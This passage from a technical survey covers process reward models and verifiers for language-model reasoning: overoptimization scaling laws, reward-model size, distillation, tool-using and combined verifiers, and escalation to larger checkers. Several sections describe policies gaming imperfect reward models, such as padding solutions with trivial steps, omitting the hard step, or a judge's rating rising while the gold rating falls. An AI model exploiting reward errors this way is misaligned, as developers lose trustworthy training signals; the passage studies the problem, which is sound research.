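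Collecting fresh labels during training is another option. Gao and colleagues calculate that replacing the reward model k times, at equal distances, adds β d log k to the final score if the coefficients stay constant. Since β is larger for small reward models, they should gain the most from fresh labels. Gao and colleagues derived this from the fitted law and didn't test it.

Their 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than their 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same distance. This seems to differ from Li and Li's result, in which the PRM did worst on the strongest generator. One difference is that Li and Li trained their PRMs on solutions from other models, so a stronger generator's text was also less familiar to the PRMs.

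The study covers only one kind of task and does not account for errors in the gold model, though a real developer's human or automatic labels would have errors too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the functional form for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

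### What the amount of labelled data allows

Gao and colleagues fitted the effect of size more cleanly than the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address the data directly. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They also show that some reward model comes within a constant factor of this bound.

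The K part of the bound comes from the limits of selection, since the best of n random draws improves only with the square root of log n. The M part comes from the limits of information, since we can identify good responses only among those the labels cover. Once K exceeds about log(pM), optimizing further can't help and risks over-optimization. For best-of-N, the useful number of candidates therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, while the gain grows very slowly.

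To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They recorded the highest gold reward each one reached with up to 8,192 candidates. The curve a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation at every size when the labels were noise-free, and about 95% to 96% when about a third of the labels were flipped.

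These results support the same shape of curve at three sizes, but they don't show how much a larger reward model helps. The theory has no term for size. It treats the reward of every response as an independent random draw, so it assumes the model has no information about a response that appears in no comparison. A real backbone has some information about such responses from pretraining, and a larger one probably has more. The bound therefore leaves out the main advantage a larger verifier would have.

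The test also used no human preferences, and it trained no policy because its substitute for reinforcement learning only reweighted existing samples. For the smallest model, the data didn't show whether √(log M) or log M fit better.

### What carries over to step scores

The same mechanism applies to PRMs, because a wide enough search will select solutions that an imperfect score wrongly rates highly. The fitted numbers don't transfer, because the laws concern graded scores for whole responses, while answers in mathematics are right or wrong and accuracy can't exceed pass@N.

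Step scores also allow a search to optimize much harder against the PRM. Suppose a system writes a ten-step solution by sampling eight versions of each step and keeping the one the PRM scores highest. This generates only about as much text as eight full solutions, but its KL divergence from the generator's original distribution is up to ten times that of best-of-8, or about 12 nats. Best-of-N over whole solutions would need about 460,000 candidates to reach 12 nats. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimization methods, and list beam search among the methods still to be studied. Still, the calculation suggests that a PRM that works well in best-of-64 may not be robust enough to guide a step-by-step search.

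Combining step scores into one reward creates weaknesses that the policy can exploit. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, ten trivial but true steps that score 0.95 each add 9.5 to it. If the reward is the lowest step score, extra true steps don't raise it, but the policy can get a high reward by writing fewer steps and leaving out the hard one. A larger backbone fixes neither problem, because both can occur even when the PRM scores each step correctly.

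When a program can check the final answer, a developer can include the result of that check in the reward, as PRIME does. A solution with a wrong answer then can't get the full reward just by exploiting the PRM's errors, so a small PRM is probably less dangerous in mathematics than in open-ended writing.

### How large the reward model needs to be for reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train InstructGPT policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, so it was a poor starting point for the value function, a second network that predicts future reward during training. It would also have required much more compute. In early experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

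This is evidence that a reward model can be much smaller than the policy it trains, at least for preferences about general requests. Training also penalized those policies for moving away from their starting point, which limits how far they can exploit a reward model.

*Math-Shepherd* used a step-level reward model built on Mistral-7B to train two policies of the same size, rewarding them after every step. The table shows their accuracy without search.

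| Policy and reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, before training | 66.6 | 19.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, outcome reward | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B, step rewards | 73.2 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, before training | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Mistral-7B, outcome reward | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| Mistral-7B, step rewards | 84.1 | 33.0 |

A 7-billion-parameter PRM therefore improved policies of its own size, and worked better than an ORM with the same backbone. The experiment did not test a larger PRM. The Qwen3 sweep described earlier did vary the size of a step-level model, and the gains from increasing it from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters extended to reinforcement learning.

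The widest recent sweep, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare two short stories, then used them to train Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion. At each update the policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge chose one, and the policy moved towards the winner. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold standard and rated the policies on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison.

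Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. For 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judge type, Raychev and colleagues fitted a straight line in the logarithms of the two sizes:

| Judge type | Elo per doubling of policy size | Elo per doubling of judge size |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning first | 119 | 116 |

A lead of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons. The gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that gave only a verdict, the rating was 1467 with a 4-billion judge, 1513 with an 8-billion judge and 1630 with a 14-billion judge. Among judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

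At the same total number of parameters, whether a larger policy or a larger judge worked better depended on the type of judge. With verdict-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 1645, against 1513 with the sizes swapped. With reasoning judges, the larger judge gave the better result, 1488 against 1402.

In one run, a policy over-optimized against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. With reasoning judges of this size, the gold rating peaked at about step 130 for the 8-billion policy, about step 320 for the 4-billion policy, and near the end of training for the smaller ones. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the 8-billion policy also had the highest peak.

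Raychev and colleagues describe their fit as a summary of a sparse grid, with one run per combination and no estimate of variation between seeds. The gold judge belongs to the same model family as the others and preferred some repetitive writing. In one setting, 94% of the best verdict-only policy's stories began with the same line. The results concern creative writing, where there is no way to check an answer, so the gain per doubling shouldn't be applied to a mathematics PRM.

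### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories at every size, but the verdict-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points. The two types of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, 235-billion-parameter judge to compare stories from two of the settings, it preferred the verdict-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm the lead.

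A cleaner comparison used several checkpoints of a single 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a stronger policy than the later one with 82.3%.

This is partly because accuracy on a fixed test set gives every mistake the same weight, while training doesn't. A mistake matters more in training if the policy often generates that kind of response, or if correcting it would have changed the policy a lot. As the policy changes, it also generates responses that aren't in the test set.

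The spread of the scores matters too. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, the average update to the policy's weights is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big], \qquad \|g\| \le \text{sd}(r)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi(y)\|^2}$$

where r is the reward for a solution y to some problem, $\bar r$ is the average reward for that problem, and sd(r) is the standard deviation. If a reward model gives all of the policy's solutions nearly the same score, the update is tiny even when the ranking is perfect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a result of this kind. They show that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly, and do worse than a less accurate one whose scores vary more.

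Rescaling the rewards across a batch doesn't solve this if most of the variation is between problems. A PRM might give high scores to every solution of an easy problem and low scores to every solution of a hard one. It could look accurate on a test set that mixes problems, but the policy would learn little about which solutions to a given problem are better.

To choose between two sizes of PRM for reinforcement learning, a developer can have both score about 16 of the policy's solutions to each of several hundred problems. The developer can then measure how often each PRM ranks a correct solution above a wrong one for the same problem, and how much its scores vary within a problem. If the larger PRM leads only on accuracy across different problems, it is unlikely to train the policy better. If it leads on both within-problem measures, a short training run with each size, scored against reference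 answers, can show whether the advantage lasts as the policy changes.

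## Replacing a large verifier with a smaller one

Larger PRMs usually find more errors and stay reliable under more search, but a best-of-N system runs its verifier on every candidate, so the verifier can use far more compute than the generator. Several methods recover part of the benefit with a smaller model. Some use the large model only during training, some run the small model for longer, and some keep the large verifier but run it on fewer solutions.

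### What a large verifier costs

Multiplying a model's parameters by the tokens it processes gives a rough measure of cost, because every token passes through every weight. Suppose a generator with 7 billion parameters writes 64 solutions of 500 tokens, and a 72-billion PRM scores them. Writing costs 7 billion × 32,000 tokens, or 224 trillion. Scoring costs 72 billion × 32,000, or 2,304 trillion. With the same budget, two 7-billion models could write and score

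$$\frac{64 \times (7+72)}{7+7} \approx 361$$

solutions instead of 64. The table gives the costs for three sizes of PRM, and the number of solutions that the generator could write for a plain majority vote with the same budget.

| PRM size | Scoring cost (trillions) | Total cost (trillions) | Scoring share | Solutions for majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48 | 272 | 18% | 78 |
| 7B | 224 | 448 | 50% | 128 |
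| 72B | 2,304 | 2,528 | 91% | 722 |

More solutions don't automatically make up for a weaker verifier. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) found in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that majority vote quickly stops improving as samples are added. A small PRM may also pick a worse solution from 361 candidates than from 64, because of the over-optimization described in the previous section.

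Elapsed time differs from this count because a generator writes its 500 tokens one after another, while a step classifier reads all 500 in one parallel pass, which uses the hardware more efficiently. The timings from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* given earlier suggest that the difference can be modest. For an 8-billion-parameter generator and a one-network PRM of the same size, the count gives a slowdown of 2.0 times, and the measured slowdown was 1.7 times. For a 70-billion-parameter generator, the count matches the measurement.

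### Training a small model on a large model's labels

Distillation means training a small model, the student, to reproduce the judgments of a larger one, the teacher. For a PRM it usually has four steps:

1. A generator writes several solutions to each of several thousand problems.
2. The teacher checks every step, either several times or alongside another labelling method.
3. The developer takes the majority verdict on each step, or discards the solutions on which the checks disagree.
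4. The student trains on what remains.

In *ScalePRM*, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and the teacher, Qwen3-32B, checked each solution 16 times. For each solution, the researchers kept one check whose step verdicts matched the majority, which gave about 63,000 examples. The student, another copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, learned to write a verdict for each step as text, with no scoring head. The table shows the student's ProcessBench F1 when trained on labels from different sources.

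| Source of labels | Student's F1 |
|---|---|
| 14B teacher, one check | 61.8 |
| 32B teacher, one check | 63.9 |
| 14B teacher, 16 checks | 65.1 |
| 32B teacher with the reference answer | 66.4 |
| 32B teacher, 16 checks | 67.5 |

Sixteen checks by the smaller teacher produced a better student than one check by the larger teacher. Repeated checking also beat giving the teacher the reference answer by 1.1 points, which is small enough to be noise, but a real advantage is plausible. The researchers say that a teacher that sees the answer tends to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound ones when it is wrong.

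Repeated checking can't remove errors that the teacher makes consistently. A single check was 76% accurate, so a majority vote of 16 checks with independent errors would have matched the researchers' annotations on about 98% of steps. The match reported earlier was only 89%, so on some steps most of the checks probably made the same mistake, and the student learned it.

Qwen's PRMs are the other main example. Qwen kept only the training labels on which sampled continuations and a 72-billion-parameter judge model agreed. The judge scored only 61.2 on ProcessBench by itself, but the 7-billion-parameter student reached 73.5. A student can beat the judge this way because labels on which two methods agree are more accurate than either method's labels alone.

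A student verifier doesn't always outperform its teacher. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that scores 83.7 on ProcessBench, as the teacher. Its 7-billion-parameter student scored 75.2 with one check per step, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 57.3.

Filtering also changes the student's training data. Zhao and colleagues discarded about 51% of their solutions because of at least one disagreement over a label. They also dropped any problem for which up to 2,048 attempts were all correct or all incorrect. The discarded problems and solutions probably include many of the hardest, so the student gets little training on them.

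The teacher only has to label the solutions once. If each check in *ScalePRM* took 1,000 tokens, labelling all 64,000 solutions would take about 33 million trillion by the measure above. Replacing a 72-billion-parameter PRM with a 7-billion one saves about 32 trillion per 500-token solution. The savings would therefore match the labelling work after about a million solutions, or 16,000 problems at best-of-64, not counting the student's training. A reinforcement learning run can score that many solutions quickly, but a small research project may never do so.

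### Letting the small model compute for longer

A step classifier does a fixed amount of computation per solution. A generative verifier, which writes out its checks, can do more by writing longer checks or by checking several times. *GenPRM* does the second. For each step of a solution:

1. The model writes an analysis of the step.
2. It writes a Python script to test the step.
3. An interpreter runs the script and returns the output to the model.
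4. The model answers yes or no, and the probability of "yes" is the step score.

The model can repeat this N times and average the scores:

$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_t^{(i)}$$

Zhao and colleagues trained these models on only 23,000 examples, all from the MATH training set. They based the labels partly on continuations, but with a stricter rule than *Math-Shepherd*. They estimated the share of continuations that reach the right answer before and after each step, and labelled the step correct only if the share after it was at least 0.8 times the share before. A step that lowers the share from 60% to 30% therefore counts as wrong, even though many continuations still succeed. At 7 billion parameters, the 0.8 rule gave an F1 of 75.2, against 73.2 for the *Math-Shepherd* rule.

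The table compares the resulting models with Qwen's step classifiers. The cost column is illustrative because the published paper doesn't give the number of tokens per step. The costs are for a 500-token solution with eight steps and 300 tokens of written checking per step, and they exclude the cost of running the scripts.

| Verifier | F1 | Weights in memory (GB) | Cost per solution (trillions) |
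|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM 1.5B, one check | 57.3 | 3 | 4 |
| GenPRM 1.5B, eight checks | 63.4 | 3 | 30 |
| Qwen 7B classifier | 73.5 | 14 | 3.5 |
| GenPRM 7B, one check | 75.2 | 14 | 20 |
| GenPRM 7B, eight checks | 80.5 | 14 | 138 |
| GenPRM 32B, one check | 77.6 | 64 | 93 |
| GenPRM 32B, eight checks | 82.6 | 64 | 630 |
| Qwen 72B classifier | 78.3 | 144 | 36 |

With eight checks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT-4o (61.9), though the difference could be due to chance, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM. With one check, neither model did so.

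The 7-billion-parameter model with eight checks uses a tenth as much memory as the 72-billion classifier, but nearly four times as much computation. To match the classifier's computation, it would have to check each step in about 73 tokens, which is hardly enough for an analysis and a script. It also has to write 2,400 tokens in sequence for each check of the whole solution, almost five times as many as the solution contains. This may suit a developer who has one small GPU and can wait for results. But a developer who wants to score millions of solutions with little computation would do better with a 7-billion classifier, which beats the 1.5-billion GenPRM by 10 points with about an eighth of the computation.

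These results also suggest that extra computation is better used on a larger backbone up to 7 billion parameters and on more checks beyond that. Doubling either the parameters or the number of checks roughly doubles the computation. Going from one check to eight added between 5.0 and 6.1 points at every size, or about 2 points per doubling. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters added 8 points per doubling, but going from 7 to 32 billion added only 1.1 per doubling.

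Most of the gain came from the written reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues trained on the same 23,000 examples to answer yes or no without written reasoning scored 60.0. Training with written reasoning but no code gave 78.8 with eight checks, and adding code raised this by only 1.7 points. Written reasoning may partly substitute for training data, since Qwen's classifier reached 73.5 with about 344,000 samples. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) provides similar evidence. Its verifier, which reasons at length, was trained on only 1% of the step labels in PRM800K and beat classifiers on ProcessBench and in best-of-N.

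Written reasoning didn't help in every setting. In *ScalePRM*, the student that explained each verdict scored 65.7, against 67.5 for the one that wrote only verdicts. One possible reason is that Zhao and colleagues started from checkpoints tuned on the output of a reasoning model, while the *ScalePRM* backbone was an ordinary instruction-tuned model. In reinforcement learning, the explaining student did better. Policies trained with it averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 44.1% for policies trained with the other student, and scored higher on all six.

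More careful checking also leaves fewer tokens for writing solutions. On AMC 2023, Zhao and colleagues found that writing more solutions and taking a majority vote gave better accuracy with a small token budget, while more checking gave better accuracy with a large one. That test has only 40 problems, too few to determine the budget at which a developer should switch.

### Giving small verifiers tools

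A very small model can fail as a verifier because it can't do the arithmetic. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to verify calculations with a growing number of three-digit numbers. The larger model stayed accurate as the calculations got longer, while the smaller one got much worse. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of that drop.

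Their method puts a filter in front of the reward model. A small model turns each candidate solution into a program, runs it, and decides from the output whether the solution passes. The final score is

$$\text{score}(y) = f(y) \times r(y)$$

where f is 1 if the solution passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the reward model's score. Kang and colleagues trained both parts on verifications written by a larger teacher. They used the same small model for both, with a separate set of add-on weights for each task.

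In the earlier odds model, the filter lowers f, the rate at which the system accepts wrong solutions. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and the code catches half of the wrong solutions the verifier accepts, the ratio t/f doubles from 3 to 6. A faulty program can also reject a correct solution, which lowers t, so a developer should measure both rates with and without the filter.

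Kang and colleagues also prove that a model checking sums of numbers below M without a tool must store an amount of information that grows at least as fast as M³, while a model with a perfect calculator needs to store none. The proof treats addition as a table of unrelated facts. A model that has learned how to add needs to store much less, so the theorem overstates the problem, though the experiment shows that the problem exists at 1 billion parameters.

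With this method, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that chose among its own solutions beat an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH. The gain is mainly in memory, because writing eight solutions with the smaller model takes as much computation as writing one with the larger, even before any checking.

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave a small verifier more freedom to use tools. The verifier plans a list of checks, runs Python over several rounds and gives a verdict. It can work forwards from the problem to the answer, or backwards from the answer to see whether the solution meets every condition. Training used 15,000 recorded checks, then reinforcement learning on 50,000 more samples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The verifier judges whole solutions, so it is closer to an ORM than to a PRM.

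The table shows accuracy when each verifier chose among 128 solutions.

| Verifier | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen's 7B PRM | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to reason | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| AgentV-RL method, Llama 3 8B | 60.6 | 90.7 | 47.0 | 40.0 |
| AgentV-RL method, Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

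The trained 4-billion-parameter verifier beat the 70-billion ORM by 23.6 points on MATH-500, but most of that lead comes from the backbone. The same Qwen3 model beat the ORM by 17 points with no verifier training, and the method did much worse on a Llama backbone twice the size. The ORM is also a weak baseline, since Qwen's 7-billion PRM beat it by 15 points. The 4-billion verifier scored 8.8 points higher than that PRM on MATH-500 and 2.1 points lower on GSM8K. Its lead on AIME was two problems out of 30.

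### Combining several imperfect verifiers

Verifiers that make different mistakes can correct each other. In the odds model, each independent verifier that accepts a solution multiplies the odds that it is right by the verifier's t/f. Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time and three independent verifiers each have a t/f of 2. If all three accept a solution, the odds rise from 2:3 to 16:3, a probability of 84%. If the three are copies of one model and always agree, the second and third add no information and the probability is only 57%.

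A combination of verifiers should give more weight to the accurate ones, and setting those weights normally requires labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 reward models and prompted judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Weights learned from all the labels beat an unweighted average by up to 11.2 points, but accuracy fell by 20.1% on average when only 1% of the labels were available.

Their system, Weaver, estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. It first turns the scores into yes-or-no votes and discards the worst verifiers. It then assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, given whether a solution is right. Under that assumption, the covariance between the votes of verifiers i and j is

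$$C_{ij} = p(1-p)(t_i - f_i)(t_j - f_j)$$

where p is the share of solutions that are right, which a handful of labelled problems can supply. With three verifiers, the unknowns can be solved for:

$$(t_1 - f_1)^2 = \frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{p(1-p)\,C_{23}}$$

If p is 0.4 and the covariances are 0.0576 for verifiers 1 and 2, 0.0288 for 1 and 3, and 0.0192 for 2 and 3, then t − f is 0.6 for verifier 1, 0.4 for verifier 2, and 0.2 for verifier 3. This identifies the best verifier without any labeled solutions. With more than three verifiers, Weaver fits the accuracies to all the pairs at once.

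The formula's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make errors independently. Verifiers that share a backbone or training data may agree because they make the same mistakes, which leads the formula to overestimate their accuracy. A pool should therefore include verifiers from several model families.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver improved on plain averaging by 17.1% and on majority vote by 13.5%. The 17.1% gain is larger than the 11.2 points that weights learned from full labels could add, so those two figures probably describe different tasks or units.

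Running 33 verifiers takes far more computation than running one large one, so they then trained a single 400-million-parameter model on Weaver's combined scores. It needed 99.97% less computation than the pool and 1/180 as much as one 72-billion-parameter verifier. The paper gives two figures for what the small model retains: 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and 98.2% of its accuracy gains. At an accuracy of about 88%, the first would mean losing about a point and the second only a few tenths of a point. Either loss would be small for such a large reduction in computation, but the result applies to whole-solution scores, and a model this small may do worse at finding the faulty step.

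### Sending only uncertain cases to the large verifier

A developer can also keep the large verifier and use it only when the small one is unsure. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out when that is worth doing. A verifier that uses little compute gives each response a score w between 0 and 1, and the system then accepts the response, rejects it or calls a verifier that uses more compute.

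Let one call to the expensive verifier cost 1, a wrongly accepted response cost a, and a wrongly rejected one cost b. The key assumption is calibration, which means that among responses with a score of w, a share w is actually correct according to the expensive verifier. The expected costs are then

$$\text{accept: } a(1-w), \qquad \text{reject: } b\,w, \qquad \text{call: } 1$$

and the cheapest choice has two thresholds:

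$$\text{reject if } w < \frac{1}{b}, \qquad \text{accept if } w > 1-\frac{1}{a}, \qquad \text{otherwise call}$$

With a = 10 and b = 5, the system rejects below 0.2, accepts above 0.9 and calls the large verifier in between. At a score of 0.6, the expected loss is 4 for accepting, 3 for rejecting and 1 for calling the verifier, so calling it is the best choice.

A verifier's scores must be decisive as well as calibrated. A verifier that gives every response the generator's average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell a good response from a bad one. Many PRMs, particularly those trained on continuation labels, aren't calibrated for this purpose either. Over-optimization also makes the candidate that best-of-N picks more likely to be misleading than its score indicates, so a developer should calibrate on the solutions that best-of-N selects.

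Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that doesn't need calibration. It adjusts the two thresholds as it runs, and audits a small random share of the cases where the weaker verifier is confident by sending them to the stronger one. They prove a limit on how far its error rates can exceed the chosen targets, whatever the quality of the weaker verifier, but the limit is loose. With a 10% audit rate and a step size of 0.05, the bound on wrongly accepted responses is 35 percentage points above the target after 1,000 wrong responses, and 3 points above it after 100,000. In their experiments, the error rates settled much closer to the targets than the bound requires.

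They tested it on small Sudoku puzzles, where a program checked each move as the expensive verifier.

| Target error rate | Puzzles solved (%) | Expensive calls per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 36.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.10 | 39.0 | 1.24 |
| 0.05 | 42.1 | 2.06 |
| 0.01 | 43.1 | 2.87 |
| Expensive verifier on every move | 44.2 | 5.32 |

The system got 80% of the available improvement with about 39% of the calls. The reduction in calls was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where two calls per problem gave 60% accuracy and 2.8 calls gave 63.5%.

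These experiments used DeepSeek-Chat, a large general model, instead of a small PRM, and either a program or GPT-4o comparing answers with the reference instead of a large PRM. With a large PRM as the second verifier, the guarantee would cover only disagreements with that PRM, not errors in the mathematics, because a large PRM also makes mistakes.

If a 7-billion-parameter PRM scores every solution and a 72-billion-parameter PRM rescores a share ρ of them, the compute relative to using the large PRM alone is (7 + 72ρ)/72. Rescoring 39% of the solutions takes about half as much compute, and the method saves compute as long as ρ is below 90%. In best-of-64, a simpler version has the small PRM pick the top eight candidates and the large one choose among them, which takes 22% of the compute needed to score all 64 with the large PRM. A wrong solution is then chosen only if both PRMs score it highly,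 but the small PRM can also drop the only correct candidate before the large one scores it.

### Where small verifiers fall short

A smaller verifier's clearest weakness is on hard problems. On MATH, the lightweight verifier tested by Kiyani and colleagues scored a correct solution above a wrong one 88% of the time at difficulty level 2, 84% at level 3 and 74% at level 5, the hardest. The average score of correct solutions also fell from 0.90 to 0.64, so an escalation system would send many more of them to the large verifier. A small PRM would probably decline at least as much. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM already trailed the 72-billion-parameter one by about 10 points at locating errors in Omni-MATH solutions.

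Extra checks recover only part of the performance lost by using a very small backbone. In *GenPRM*, going from 7 to 1.5 billion parameters lowered the score by 17.9 points, and running eight checks per step recovered 6.1 of those points. Zhao and colleagues found that extra checks helped more on harder problems, so a developer with a limited budget can use them only on those.

The smaller verifier is also weak on subjects outside its training data, as the larger Qwen PRM's lead on MMLU STEM suggested. Distillation on mathematics problems can't teach the student facts about chemistry, and a Python interpreter doesn't supply them either, though a search tool might. *T1* allows for a filter that retrieves documents instead of running code.

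Written reasoning seems to help a verifier outside its training domain. The verifier in *Process Reward Models That Think* beat classifiers on subsets of GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). This result favours a reasoning verifier over one with a scoring head on unfamiliar material, but it doesn't show how much less accurate a small reasoning verifier is than a large one.
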